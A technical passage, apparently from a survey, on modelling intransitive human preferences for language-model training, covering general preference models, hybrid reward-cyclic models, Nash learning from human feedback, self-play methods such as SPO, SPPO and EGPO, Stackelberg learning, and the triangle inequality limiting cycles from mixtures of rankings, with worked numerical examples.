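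- In A's plane, A has (1, 0) and B has (0, ½ s(A ≻ B)), which contributes ½ s(A ≻ B).
- In B's plane, A has (0, ½ s(B ≻ A)) and B has (1, 0), which contributes −½ s(B ≻ A), or ½ s(A ≻ B).

In every other plane, both responses have g = 0, so the contribution is zero. The total is s(A ≻ B), as required.

This construction is a lookup table. It proves that embeddings can store any cycle, but not that a network will learn the right vectors from noisy votes or place new responses correctly. It also uses more planes than necessary. A second theorem in the paper shows that k planes are enough for 2k responses, and three responses need only one.

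The theorems allow vectors of any length, whereas the trained model uses vectors of length 1. Adding one plane resolves this difference. One can shrink all the vectors, raise the gate values to compensate, and then set each response's g-coordinate in the new plane so that its full vector has length 1. The new plane adds nothing to any score because h = 0 there for every response. The same step makes Bradley-Terry an exact special case of the unit-length model.

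Zhang and colleagues used one to four planes in their experiments. Four planes are far too few to represent arbitrary preferences among all the responses a language model can produce to a prompt, so in practice GPM relies on real preferences being much simpler than that.

### When a cycle leaves no room for a better response

Suppose every judge prefers a fourth response, D, to A, B and C. D might open with the formula, explain it with an example, and put the derivation at the end. If A, B and C form a cycle in a single plane, GPM cannot represent the preference for D.

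In the 120-degree example, the vectors of A, B and C add up to zero. Because the score is linear in each vector, D's scores against the three responses also add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive. The table shows three possible directions for D.

| Direction of D | D against A | D against B | D against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | −0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 90° | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 300° | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 |

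Lengthening D's vector doesn't help, because it multiplies all three scores by the same amount.

The same is true of any cycle in one plane, whether or not the vectors are evenly spaced. To beat every member of the cycle, D would need all their vectors to lie within the 180 degrees anticlockwise of its own. They would then lie in one half-plane and form a ranking rather than a cycle. For the same reason, no response in that plane can lose to every member, so a model with one plane could not rank even a blank answer below A, B and C.

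In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) object to GPM because of this geometry. They argue that GPM entangles ranking with cyclicity, because the same planes have to represent both. According to the first part of their theorem, GPM can represent a cycle together with a response that beats all its members if and only if it has at least two planes.

Their construction uses two planes. The cycle stays in the first plane, and all its members share the vector (1, 0) in the second. D has (0, 0) in the first plane and (0, −1) in the second. The shared vector adds nothing to the scores within the cycle, and D beats every member with a score of 1.

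According to the second part of the theorem, for any fixed number of planes, some cycle rules out a dominant response D. But the proof shows only that no D can beat every member of a cycle that is repeated in every plane. A single plane with longer vectors would give the same scores within the cycle and leave the other planes free for D.

A narrower version of the claim is true if the model has to match exact scores. For example, five responses could form a circle in which each beats the next two by the same amount. Reproducing these scores takes two planes, and in any two-plane representation the five vectors add up to zero, so no further response can beat all five. A third plane would make that possible.

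The objection is therefore weaker than the theorem makes it seem, since GPM can always represent a given dominant response if it has enough planes. The objection still matters in practice, because developers fix the number of planes before training, without knowing how complicated the cycles are, and GPM reserves none of that capacity for overall quality.

### Adding a scalar reward to the cyclic term

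Huang and colleagues propose the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic (HRC) model, which adds a Bradley-Terry reward to the GPM score:

s(A ≻ B) = r(A) − r(B) + c(A, B),

where c(A, B) is the score from the embeddings, including the scale gate. One language model produces the reward, the embedding and the gate values through three separate output layers. The model clips the reward to a fixed range and rescales the embedding to length 1. Training fits all the parts together to the same comparisons, with a constant weight on each of the two terms. A version with d planes has 2d + 1 numbers per response and still needs only one run for each.

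The reward term makes it easy to represent a response that beats all the others. Let A, B and C form the 120-degree cycle with rewards of 0 and a gate value of 1, and let D have a reward of 2. The cyclic term always lies between −1 and 1, so D scores at least 1 against each of the others and wins at least 73% of the time, whatever the direction of its vector. A blank answer with a reward of −2 would lose to A, B and C at least 73% of the time. For this to work, rewards must be able to differ by more than the largest cyclic term.

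HRC is no more expressive than a GPM with one extra plane. Huang and colleagues note that GPM can represent the reward as a pair of coordinates (r, c) with c constant, so HRC is a GPM with one plane restricted to that form. Any advantage comes from reserving that plane for the ranking, which may make the ranking easier to learn. In their synthetic tests, HRC was faster than GPM at learning a dominant response alongside a cycle.

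The two terms do not separate ranking from cycles perfectly. The cyclic term has no effect on a response's average score only if the embeddings average to zero. In one trained model, Huang and colleagues found an average of about (0.13, −0.51), which is far from zero for vectors of length 1. The cyclic term could therefore give some responses an overall advantage, and Huang and colleagues accept that it may capture part of the ranking. This makes r alone an unreliable measure of how the model rates a response's overall quality.

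The split can be corrected after training. Let m be the average embedding for a prompt. Subtracting m from every embedding and adding each response's cyclic score against m to its reward leaves every prediction s(A ≻ B) unchanged. The new embeddings average to zero, so the reward then contains all of each response's average advantage.

### Splitting a table of preferences into two parts

The same split applies to any table of log-odds in which every pair has been compared. Each response's rating is its average log-odds against all the responses, counting 0 against itself. The differences between ratings form the transitive part of the table, which a Bradley-Terry model could represent. The remainder is the cyclic part, which averages to zero for every response.

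When A beats B with probability 2/3, B beats C with probability 2/3, and A beats C with probability 0.7, the ratings are 0.51 for A, 0 for B and −0.51 for C. Subtracting the rating differences leaves a score of 0.18 each for A over B, B over C, and C over A. These scores add up to the cycle sum of 0.54. For the pooled votes of the three groups, by contrast, all the ratings are zero and the whole table is cyclic.

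HodgeRank (Jiang et al., 2011) extends the split to data with missing pairs. It uses least squares to find the ratings whose differences are closest to the observed scores, then divides the remainder into loops of three items and longer loops that arise when comparisons are missing. *The Network HHD* (2020) proves that this kind of decomposition is equivalent to finding the nearest perfectly transitive set of scores.

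Balduzzi and colleagues brought the idea to machine learning in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), which is about comparing game-playing programs. These programs are often given Elo ratings, which use the same formula as Bradley-Terry. The paper's multidimensional Elo adds terms that can represent cycles. According to *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022), multidimensional Elo builds the ratings from each player's total log-odds against the others, then splits the remainder into planes. HRC has the same form, but a language model computes its rewards and vectors from the text, so HRC can score responses that nobody has compared.

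Huang and colleagues base their theoretical justification on a 2019 paper by Balduzzi and colleagues, which extends the decomposition from tables to functions of embeddings. They also prove that the decomposition is unique for a given distribution of opponents. A response's rating is its average score against that distribution, so changing the opponents can change the rating, just as changing the available alternatives can change the result of a Borda count.

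*On the Limitations of Elo* disputes that the transitive part should be a difference of ratings, arguing that real games are often transitive without being additive. One player can be reliably better than another even though no set of ratings reproduces all the winning probabilities. For example, the unit vectors at 0, 40 and 80 degrees form a clear ranking, but the decomposition would still produce a cyclic part.

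Singh and Davidov show in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* exactly when a cyclic part becomes a preference cycle among three items. If neighbouring items differ by α in rating and the cyclic part adds β to each link of the loop, then A beats B and B beats C by α + β each, and A beats C by 2α − β. The preferences form a cycle only if β is more than twice α. Strong stochastic transitivity holds as long as α is more than twice β. In the example above, α is 0.51 and β is 0.18, so even the strong condition holds.

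This threshold makes it unreliable to label data simply "transitive" or "cyclic". *The Network HHD* points out that two sets of nearly identical probabilities can fall on opposite sides of it. The sizes of the two parts differ only slightly between two such sets, so they better indicate how cyclic the preferences are.

### Finding the loops behind a cyclic part

GPM and HRC can represent a cyclic part, but their vectors don't show which responses cause it. Singh and Davidov describe the cyclic part as a sum of loops of three items, but the same cyclic part can be written as many different sums. Ten items have 120 possible loops, while the cyclic part has only 36 dimensions (45 pairs minus the 9 dimensions that the ratings account for). Even with four items, any one loop equals a combination of the other three.

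Singh and Davidov look for the description with the fewest loops. They estimate the cyclic part of every pair and mark the pairs where it differs significantly from zero. They first fit a model with ratings alone. If that fails a test of fit, they add loops whose three pairs are all marked, then loops with two marked pairs, then loops with one, stopping as soon as the model passes.

As the number of comparisons of each pair grows, the probability that the chosen loops can account for the true cyclic part approaches 1. Recovering exactly the right loops requires stronger conditions, including that no two of the true loops share more than one item. When loops share more than one item, the same data can have several equally short descriptions.

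The result is easier to interpret than an embedding because it identifies particular triples. It is less useful for training a language model because the method needs repeated comparisons of the same items and cannot predict preferences for a new response. Singh and Davidov developed it mainly for numerical margins of preference, although they also discuss choices between two options. They assume that a small number of loops produced the data, and acknowledge that this assumption generally cannot be tested directly.

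Singh and Davidov also exclude cases in which items' scores vary over time or with recorded characteristics, because such variation is not by itself a cycle in a fixed set of preferences. Applied to the pooled votes of the three groups, the method would correctly find a loop through A, B and C, but it could not show that the loop came from mixing three transitive groups.

### Adding context to a model that can represent cycles

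Conditioning on context and modelling intransitive preference are compatible. GPM and HRC already condition on the prompt, which affects both the embeddings and the scale gate. A developer can add a description of the user or the criterion to the prompt, and the model will then predict preferences within that context without assuming those preferences are transitive.

With the group label in the prompt, HRC could learn a separate scalar reward for each of the three groups and set the cyclic term to zero. If the judges were identical and their votes still formed a cycle, the label would carry no information and the model could keep the cycle. The developer would not have to decide in advance which kind of population produced the data. Comparing the size of the cyclic term with and without the context would also roughly indicate how much of the cycle the context explains, provided the embeddings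 average to zero in both cases.

A preference model that can represent cycles still needs context. When each of the three groups follows its own Bradley-Terry model, knowing the group improves prediction far more than reproducing the pooled cycle does. Zhang and colleagues' own cyclic test sets switch the criterion from one comparison to the next, so naming the criterion in the prompt would remove those cycles too.

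The extra flexibility also increases the risk of overfitting. Since Bradley-Terry is a special case of the general model, a sufficiently large general model can fit unlimited data at least as well. With few votes per pair, however, it can fit cycles that arose by chance. A scalar reward cannot fit these cycles, which is an advantage if the real preferences are close to transitive.

A general preference model also does not determine which response is best. In the 120-degree cycle, A, B and C all have an average score of zero against one another. A would have the highest average if most opponents were copies of B, and B would have the highest if most were copies of C. Training a language model on these scores therefore requires choosing which opponents its responses should be compared with.

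## The case for replacing reward maximisation with a Nash equilibrium

Training with a reward model aims for the response with the highest reward, but in a preference cycle no response is best, because each one loses to another. Suppose judges prefer A to B with probability 0.6, B to C with probability 0.7, and C to A with probability 0.8. A developer could pick a fixed opponent, such as the language model before training, and train a new model to beat it. If the old model always answers A, the best reply is C. If the developer then trains again with each new model as the next opponent, the best reply changes from C to B, then to A, then back to C, so training never settles.

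The alternative is to look for a policy that no opponent beats more than half the time. No single response in the example meets that condition, but a random choice among the three can.

### The preference game

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, set up the problem as a game between two policies. A policy π produces each response y to a given prompt with probability π(y). Each player chooses a policy, each policy produces a response, and a judge picks the better one. The first player's payoff is the probability of winning,

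P(π ≻ π′) = Σ π(y) π′(y′) P(y ≻ y′), summing over all pairs of responses,

where a response ties with itself at 1/2. The second player's payoff is 1 minus this. The target of training is the policy with the best worst case:

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum of P(π ≻ π′) over all rivals π′.

When the number of possible responses is finite, there is always a policy π* that wins at least half the time against any rival. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player has a policy that guarantees a certain payoff, and the two guarantees add up to 1. The players have the same options and rules, so each guarantee is 1/2. A policy π* with this guarantee is a Nash policy. When both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so they are in a Nash equilibrium.

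If one response beats all the others, the Nash policy always produces it. Under Bradley-Terry, the response with the highest reward beats the others, so the Nash objective and reward maximisation agree whenever a scalar reward explains the preferences and training can reach any policy. They disagree when the preferences form a cycle.

### Solving a cycle of three responses

The table gives the probability that the response in each row beats the response in each column.

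| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Let p, q and r be the probabilities with which a policy produces A, B and C. A rival's win rate is an average of the win rates of its responses, so it is enough to check that no single response beats the policy. If all three are in use, each must win exactly half the time, which means that its gains and losses relative to 1/2 cancel:

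- For A, 0.1q − 0.3r = 0, so q = 3r.
- For B, 0.2r − 0.1p = 0, so p = 2r.
- For C, 0.3p − 0.2q = 0, which holds for these values.

Since the probabilities add up to 1, r is 1/6. The Nash policy plays A, B and C with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. Against this policy, the three responses win as follows:

- A wins 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.6 + 1/6 × 0.2 = 0.5.
- B wins 1/3 × 0.4 + 1/2 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.7 = 0.5.
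- C wins 1/3 × 0.8 + 1/2 × 0.3 + 1/6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Each response's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. B has the largest share because C beats A by the largest margin.

A Bradley-Terry model trained on equally many comparisons of each pair would give B and C the same reward and A a lower one. A policy that maximised this reward would produce B, C or a mixture of them, but never A. For every such policy, some other policy beats it at least 53% of the time. A policy that always produces B, for example, loses to A 60% of the time. The Nash policy includes A, even though A has the lowest average win rate, because A is the only response that beats B.

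The Nash policy also doesn't depend on how often each pair appears in the data, provided the preference model is accurate. Unlike a Borda count, it doesn't depend on how many near-copies of a response there are either. If B came in a hundred equivalent wordings, they would share B's probability of 1/2, and the other responses' probabilities would stay the same.

Munos and colleagues argue that a Nash policy also responds more smoothly to changes in the population. In their example, three types of people each have one strong preference and are indifferent about the other two pairs. One type prefers y₂ to y₁, another y₁ to y₃, and the last y₃ to y₂. With equal numbers of each type, the Nash policy produces all three responses equally often. If the first type falls from 33.3% to 30.3% of the population and the others grow equally, the Nash policy produces y₁ and y₂ 34.8% of the time each and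 y₃ 30.3% of the time. For this new population, a policy that maximised a Bradley-Terry reward would produce only y₁, and it would switch to producing only y₂ if the first type became slightly more common than the others.

That comparison makes reward maximisation look worse than it is in ordinary practice, because developers normally add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With such a penalty, a small difference in reward has only a small effect on the policy. The smoothness therefore comes partly from allowing randomness, which reward training with a penalty also does. However, only the Nash objective sets the probabilities to limit how badly the policy can lose.

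### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), the method of Munos and colleagues, starts by training a preference model on both responses together. It then searches for a Nash policy of a slightly different game, with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π₀, usually the language model before this stage of training. The preference model is more reliable on responses like those in its training data, and the penalty discourages the policy from producing very different ones. With a penalty of strength τ, the payoff is

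P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, π₀) + τ KL(π′, π₀),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Each player pays for its own distance from the reference policy. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, whereas the original game can have several.

The equilibrium policy satisfies

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp( P(y ≻ π) / τ ),

where ∝ means that the right-hand side is rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The penalty has a cost. In the example, if the reference policy plays the three responses equally often and τ is 0.1, the equilibrium plays A, B and C about 24%, 48% and 28% of the time. Always producing B beats this policy about 53% of the time. The guarantee of 1/2 now applies to the penalised payoff, and only approximately to the judges' actual choices.

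To find the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, a variant of mirror descent, which is a standard way of optimising probabilities in small steps. With a step size η, each update works as follows:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy, giving m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ητ) π₀(y)^(ητ).
2. Find each response's win rate against the mixture, P(y ≻ m).
3. Set the new policy to π(y) ∝ m(y) exp( η P(y ≻ m) ).

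The update raises the probability of responses that beat the mixture and lowers that of responses that lose to it. Ordinary mirror descent would include the same pull towards the reference policy, but would measure win rates against the current policy. By using the mixture as the opponent too, Munos and colleagues can prove that

KL(π*, new π) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π*, old π) + 2η²,

where π* is now the equilibrium of the penalised game. The first term shrinks the distance at every update, and the second limits the error from taking a finite step. With suitably decreasing steps, the distance after T updates is at most 8 / (τ²(T + 1)). For τ = 0.1, it takes about 80,000 updates to bring this bound below 0.01, although actual progress may be faster.

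The theorem assumes that the algorithm can set the probability of every response separately. A language model has too many possible responses for that, so Munos and colleagues use policy gradients instead. The current policy generates one response and the mixture generates another. The preference model compares them, and its output, minus 1/2 and minus the penalty, is the reward for the first response. The mixing weight becomes adjustable. At 0 the policy plays against itself, and at 1 it plays against the reference policy. Intermediate weights did best in their summarisation experiment.

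Sampling from the mixture is difficult because its probabilities are products of powers of two models' probabilities, and rescaling them to sum to one requires a sum over all responses. As Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) note in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, the practical version samples token by token, which only approximates the mixture. Munos and colleagues also describe Nash-EMA, in which the opponent is a language model whose parameters are a moving average of past parameters.

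### SPO and why one policy is enough

A more traditional way to find a Nash equilibrium is to train two policies against each other. For language models this doubles the memory needed, and adversarial training of two networks is often unstable. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) show in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the second policy is unnecessary. Their method, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), aims for a minimax winner, their term for the Nash policy of the game without a penalty.

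The argument relies on symmetry. Two players start with the same policy and use the same update rule, and each player's payoff is its win rate against the other's current policy. Because the current policies are identical, any new policy would earn the same payoff for either player, so both players make the same update. Their policies therefore remain identical after every round, and training needs only one player.

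Self-play works with any no-regret rule, meaning an update rule whose average payoff over many rounds approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The proof is short. A policy wins exactly half the time against itself, so self-play earns 1/2 in every round. If the total regret after T rounds is R, then for any response y,

average over the T rounds of P(y ≻ πₜ) ≤ 1/2 + R/T.

The left-hand side is also y's win rate against the average policy, which picks one of the T rounds at random and uses that round's policy. No response can therefore have a win rate above 1/2 + R/T against the average policy, and R/T approaches zero as training continues. When one option beats all the others by a clear margin, Swamy and colleagues prove faster convergence, at a rate of roughly 1/T instead of 1/√T.

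In practice, SPO samples several behaviours from the current policy, compares them with one another, and uses each one's win rate as its reward. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the policy. This reward changes as the policy changes, unlike the reward from a fixed reward model. For example, if people prefer A to B and C to A, then A has a high reward while the policy mostly produces B, but C has a high reward once the policy mostly produces A.

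Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small choice problems and simulated robots, where it could compare each new attempt with a queue of recent ones. With a language model, SPO needs several fresh responses to each prompt, because responses to different prompts are not comparable.

### SPPO and its squared loss

Wu and colleagues independently developed another method with the same full name, which they abbreviate to SPPO. It also trains a policy against itself without a penalty towards a fixed reference policy, but Wu and colleagues designed it for language models. They start from the multiplicative-weights update:

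πₜ₊₁(y) = πₜ(y) exp( η P(y ≻ πₜ) ) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. SPO reduces to the same formula when its no-regret rule is multiplicative weights and each task consists of a single choice, such as a response to a prompt. The difference is in how the two methods carry out the update. SPO passes the win rate to a reinforcement learning algorithm, whereas SPPO fits the update by regression.

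Taking logarithms turns the update into a target for each response:

log( πₜ₊₁(y) / πₜ(y) ) = η P(y ≻ πₜ) − log Z.

SPPO generates K responses to each prompt from the current model, estimates their win rates by comparing them with one another, and replaces log Z by η/2. It then trains the next model π to minimise the average of

( log( π(y) / πₜ(y) ) − η( estimated win rate of y − 1/2 ) )².

A response's probability should rise if it wins more than half its comparisons, fall if it wins fewer than half, and stay the same if it wins exactly half.

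Wu and colleagues justify approximating log Z by the constant η/2 by assuming that each comparison is a certain win or a certain loss, both equally likely. This assumption is unnecessary when η is small. The average win rate of responses from πₜ against πₜ is always 1/2, so log Z differs from η/2 by at most η²/8. When η is larger, the approximation can fail, and the targets may then describe probabilities that do not add up to 1.

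Other methods avoid estimating Z by taking the difference between two responses' targets, which cancels it. Direct preference optimisation and identity preference optimisation (IPO) both do this, and IPO uses a squared loss on pairs. Wu and colleagues object that such losses control only the gap between the two responses. Training can widen the gap by making the losing response much less likely, without making the winner more likely. SPPO sets a separate target for each response, so it raises the winner's likelihood and lowers the loser's.

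Comparing all K responses with one another takes a lot of computation with a pair model, and much less with an embedding-based model such as GPM or HRC.

### When the average converges but the last policy does not

The guarantees for SPO and SPPO apply to the average of all the policies produced during training. To use that average, a developer would have to save every version of the model and pick one at random for each response. Averaging the models' parameters takes far fewer computing resources but generally gives a different policy. Developers would normally release one of these models, and the guarantees don't apply to any single one. The practical version of SPO, for example, returns whichever policy does best on validation data.

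The multiplicative-weights update shows how large the difference can be. In the example with A, B and C, the Nash policy π* ties with every response, so it wins exactly half the time against any πₜ. Substituting the update into the definition of the divergence gives

KL(π*, πₜ₊₁) = KL(π*, πₜ) + log Z − η/2.

Because the exponential function is convex, log Z is at least η/2, and it is strictly larger whenever the responses in use have different win rates. The individual policies therefore move away from the Nash policy at every step, circling it while their average approaches it.

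This behaviour is visible in one of Swamy and colleagues' experiments. A simulated four-legged robot moves on a flat surface, and its final positions are compared by their angles around the centre. Each position loses to those in the 45-degree slice ahead of it. A minimax winner would spread the robot's final positions around a circle. During training, the robot instead moved from one part of the circle to the next, covering it only on average over time.

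A last-iterate guarantee applies to the final policy. Nash-MD has one because its pull towards the reference policy counteracts movement away from the equilibrium. SPO can also have one if it uses optimistic mirror descent, which updates the policy using a prediction of the opponent's next move.

### Looking ahead and adding a second anchor

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, obtain a faster last-iterate guarantee with an extra step. EGPO first makes a trial update against the current policy. It then returns to the current policy and makes the real update against the trial policy. Both updates also pull the policy towards the reference policy.

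A single step in the A, B and C example shows why this helps. With equal starting probabilities, η set to 1 and no pull towards the reference policy, the divergence from the Nash policy is initially 0.0872. An ordinary multiplicative-weights step raises it to 0.0883, while a step with the trial update lowers it to 0.0861. In an ordinary step, the policy responds to an opponent that is about to change. The trial update approximates that change, so the policy spirals towards the Nash policy instead of away from it.

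Zhou and colleagues prove that each update multiplies the distance to the equilibrium of the penalised game by about 1 − ητ. Random errors in the win rates do not change this rate, but they stop progress at a distance that depends on the variance of the errors. With a weak enough penalty, the last policy comes within ε of an equilibrium of the original game after roughly 1/ε updates. The averaged policies in SPO and SPPO need about 1/ε² updates to come that close.

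The result requires η to be at most 1 / (τ + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible responses. For three responses and τ = 0.1, the largest permitted step is about 0.14, which shrinks the distance by about 1.4% per update. A language model has so many possible responses that the permitted step is close to zero. The theorem therefore explains why EGPO is stable in small games but gives no useful convergence rate for language models.

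EGPO also has a practical advantage in how it makes each update. Many earlier methods define the next policy as the one that minimises a loss, then approximate it with a few gradient steps, and the resulting errors can accumulate. Zhou and colleagues show that each EGPO update equals a single gradient step on a version of the IPO loss. This equality requires pairs of responses drawn uniformly from everything the model could produce, most of which would be meaningless text. Their implementation approximates this by sampling from the current model at a high temperature, which makes less likely words more common.

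In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) criticise the uniform sampling as impractical for language models. They study policies whose probabilities all depend on shared parameters, as in a neural network. For these policies, plain self-play has a last-iterate guarantee only if the penalty is strong enough. It remains open whether weaker penalties cause instability or the proof requires a stronger penalty than necessary, but in their small synthetic games self-play did not improve steadily when the penalty was weak.

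A developer could strengthen the penalty, but that would keep the final policy closer to the reference policy. Tiapkin and colleagues avoid this by adding a temporary penalty for moving away from the previous policy. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Fix the current policy as a second anchor, alongside the reference policy.
2. Use self-play to find an approximate equilibrium of the game with both penalties.
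3. Make the result the new second anchor and repeat.

The second, temporary penalty disappears as successive policies become identical, so the process ends at the equilibrium of the original penalised game. If the temporary penalty is ten times as strong as the permanent one, the total penalty in each round is eleven times as strong as the permanent one alone, which makes self-play more stable. The bound on the distance to the equilibrium then shrinks by about 5% per round if self-play solves each round's game exactly. A weaker temporary penalty would reduce the number of rounds but make each round's game harder to solve.

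The practical version, Nash Prox, does not run each round to completion and uses a moving average of the model's recent parameters as its second anchor. The guarantee does not strictly apply to this shortcut, and even the full method assumes regularity conditions that are hard to verify for a large language model.

### Moving in turn

All the methods so far treat the game as simultaneous, so a Nash policy has to randomise whenever no single response beats or ties with all the others. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that randomness is undesirable where users need consistent answers. In their game, a Leader produces a response, and a Follower sees it and tries to beat it with another. The Leader tries to lose as rarely as possible.

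Without penalties, the Leader gains nothing by randomising, because the Follower sees the actual response. It should choose the response with the highest worst-case win rate. In the A, B and C example, A's worst win rate is 0.2, B's is 0.4 and C's is 0.3, so the Leader produces B and the Follower answers with A. The Leader's answer is consistent but wins only 40% of the time, while a Nash policy is guaranteed to win at least 50%.

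The Follower can also refine its own answers. Given A, it produces C, and given C, it produces B, so repeated refinement covers the whole cycle. Pásztor and colleagues see this as a way to serve individuals whose tastes differ from the population's.

Their three types of annotator have the same rankings as the hurried, learner and trained judges in the compound-interest example. Suppose those groups make up 40%, 35% and 25% of users. The Leader produces the formula, A, which is the largest group's favourite. Refinement then gives the derivation, C, followed by the worked example, B. Hurried users get their favourite immediately, trained users after one refinement, and learners after two. But each refinement beats only the response before it, and a hurried user who asked for one would go from their favourite response to their least favourite. The system therefore needs some way to determine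 when to stop.

Pásztor and colleagues train the two roles with gradient updates at two speeds. They argue that the Follower has an easier task than a player in a simultaneous game, because it responds to a visible answer instead of an opponent's changing policy.

### Changing the game during training

The preferences that define the game can also change during training. Huang and colleagues combine HRC with self-play in a time-varying game, where a developer can change the weight of HRC's reward term or cyclic term between rounds.

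The A, B and C example shows how much this can change the target. Its log-odds split into ratings of −0.33 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.18 for C, plus a cyclic part of 0.88 for each link of the cycle. With ratings alone, C beats both others, so the Nash policy always produces C. With the cyclic part at half weight, B beats both others, so the policy always produces B. At full weight, the preferences form a cycle and the Nash policy is again the mixture of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6.

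A training schedule that introduced the cyclic part gradually would therefore change the target policy during training. Starting with the ranking could help the model learn early to avoid responses that nearly everyone dislikes. However, the usual self-play argument would then apply to the average of all the games used during training. To reach the Nash policy of the real preferences, the schedule would have to end with the correct weights and keep them long enough for the policy to adjust.

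### A cycle among policies without a cycle among responses

Comparisons between policies can form a cycle even when the responses themselves have a perfectly consistent ranking. Munos and colleagues demonstrate this with a version of a puzzle about non-transitive dice. The possible outcomes are the numbers 1 to 9, and the higher number always wins. Three policies each choose equally among three numbers:

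- π₁ chooses from 2, 4 and 9.
- π₂ chooses from 1, 6 and 8.
- π₃ chooses from 3, 5 and 7.

When π₁ plays π₂, there are nine equally likely pairs. The 2 and the 4 each beat only the 1, while the 9 beats all three numbers, so π₁ wins with probability 5/9. π₂ beats π₃ and π₃ beats π₁ with the same probability. The three policies form a cycle even though every outcome has a fixed numerical rank.

The cycle arises because the game so far allows only these policies. A policy that always produces 9 beats π₂ and π₃ every time. It beats π₁ two times in three and otherwise ties, so its win rate against π₁ is 5/6 if a tie counts as half a win. No policy can beat it, because no outcome is higher than 9. If all policies are allowed, always producing 9 is the Nash policy, and maximising the number as a scalar reward gives the same policy.

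If the players could choose only the three original policies or mixtures of them, the Nash solution would use each with probability 1/3. That mixture produces every number from 1 to 9 equally often, and a policy that always produces 9 beats it 94% of the time. The quality of an equilibrium is therefore limited by the set of policies that training can reach.

The example also limits what we can infer about human preferences from comparing trained models. Zhou and colleagues describe a judge model's preferences as non-transitive because one trained model beat another head to head but did slightly worse than it did against the reference model. Those results do not form a preference cycle, and averaging over many responses could produce them even if every response had a fixed score.

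Restrictions on the policy can also make the Nash objective and reward maximisation choose different policies when preferences contain no cycle. In another example from Munos and colleagues, preferences between responses X, Y and Z follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with rewards of 0, log 9 and log 2. Without restrictions, both objectives choose Y. If the policy must produce X exactly twice as often as Y, reward maximisation chooses X two-thirds of the time and Y one-third, because this mixture has an average reward of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always producing Z. The Nash objective chooses Z, which beats the mixture 50.5% of the time. A penalty for moving away from a reference policy acts as a softer restriction of this kind, so regularised Nash training and regularised reward training can produce different policies even when preferences are transitive.

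## When a context variable can explain a cycle and when it cannot

The three groups of judges in the compound-interest example produce a cycle even though each group has a transitive ranking. But there is a limit on how large the majorities in such a cycle can be, unless judges compare different pairs of responses under different mixes of contexts.

### The triangle inequality

Suppose each context z ranks the responses without ties and accounts for a share w(z) of the judgements that is the same for every pair. Then P(A ≻ B) is the sum of w(z) over the contexts that rank A above B.

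No ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A. At most two of these three links hold in any context, so each context adds at most 2w(z) to the sum of the three probabilities. Because the shares add up to 1,

P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) + P(C ≻ A) ≤ 2.

This is the triangle inequality. Its name makes more sense in an equivalent form:

P(C ≻ A) ≤ P(C ≻ B) + P(B ≻ A).

Anyone who ranks C above A must also rank C above B or B above A. The share of judges who prefer C to A therefore cannot exceed the share who prefer C to B plus the share who prefer B to A.

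A ranking can satisfy at most m − 1 of the m links in a cycle, so the probabilities of the links add up to at most m − 1. This limit follows from the triangle inequality. For four responses, adding the inequality for A, B and C to the one for A, C and D gives a total of at most 4. That total includes P(C ≻ A) and P(A ≻ C), which add up to 1, so the probabilities of the cycle's four links add up to at most 3. A majority of 75% on every link therefore exceeds the limit for a cycle of three responses but not for a cycle of four.

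### Why noise does not raise the limit

The randomness of Bradley-Terry choices within a context does not permit stronger cycles. Each draw of the model's Gumbel errors gives A, B and C perceived utilities that rank them, and the probability that A ranks above B across draws is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability.

Every Bradley-Terry context therefore has the same pairwise probabilities as some mixture of rankings. Combining several such contexts in fixed shares gives another mixture of rankings, so the triangle inequality still applies. The inequality also holds if judges make new errors at each comparison, because the probability for each pair stays the same.

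The argument also covers other kinds of noise. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) classifies both Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's model as random utility models, in which each response has a fixed quality plus a random error. *Primary Facets of Order Polytopes* (Doignon and Rexhep, 2015) credits Block and Marschak (1960) with the general result that random utility models and mixtures of rankings allow exactly the same pairwise probabilities, provided exact ties never occur.

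Adding simple carelessness to a mixture of rankings doesn't let it explain any more cycles. A judge who follows a ranking but picks the wrong response with probability ε on each pair has the same choice probabilities as one who uses the ranking with probability 1 − ε and its reverse with probability ε.

The converse is nearly true. A Bradley-Terry context with very large utility gaps is almost a fixed ranking, so for three responses, a fixed mix of Bradley-Terry contexts can match any probabilities between 0 and 1 whose sum around the circle is strictly between 1 and 2. (The lower limit is the triangle inequality for the reverse circle.) If the sum is exactly 2, a mix can get arbitrarily close to the probabilities but cannot match them exactly.

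### Which cycles pass

The table applies the inequality to the cycles from earlier examples.

| Example | Probabilities of the links | Sum | Fixed mix of transitive contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three groups with Bradley-Terry noise | 0.527, 0.527, 0.527 | 1.58 | Possible |
| Non-transitive dice | 5/9, 5/9, 5/9 | 1.67 | Possible |
| Three groups with fixed rankings | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 2 | Possible only without noise |
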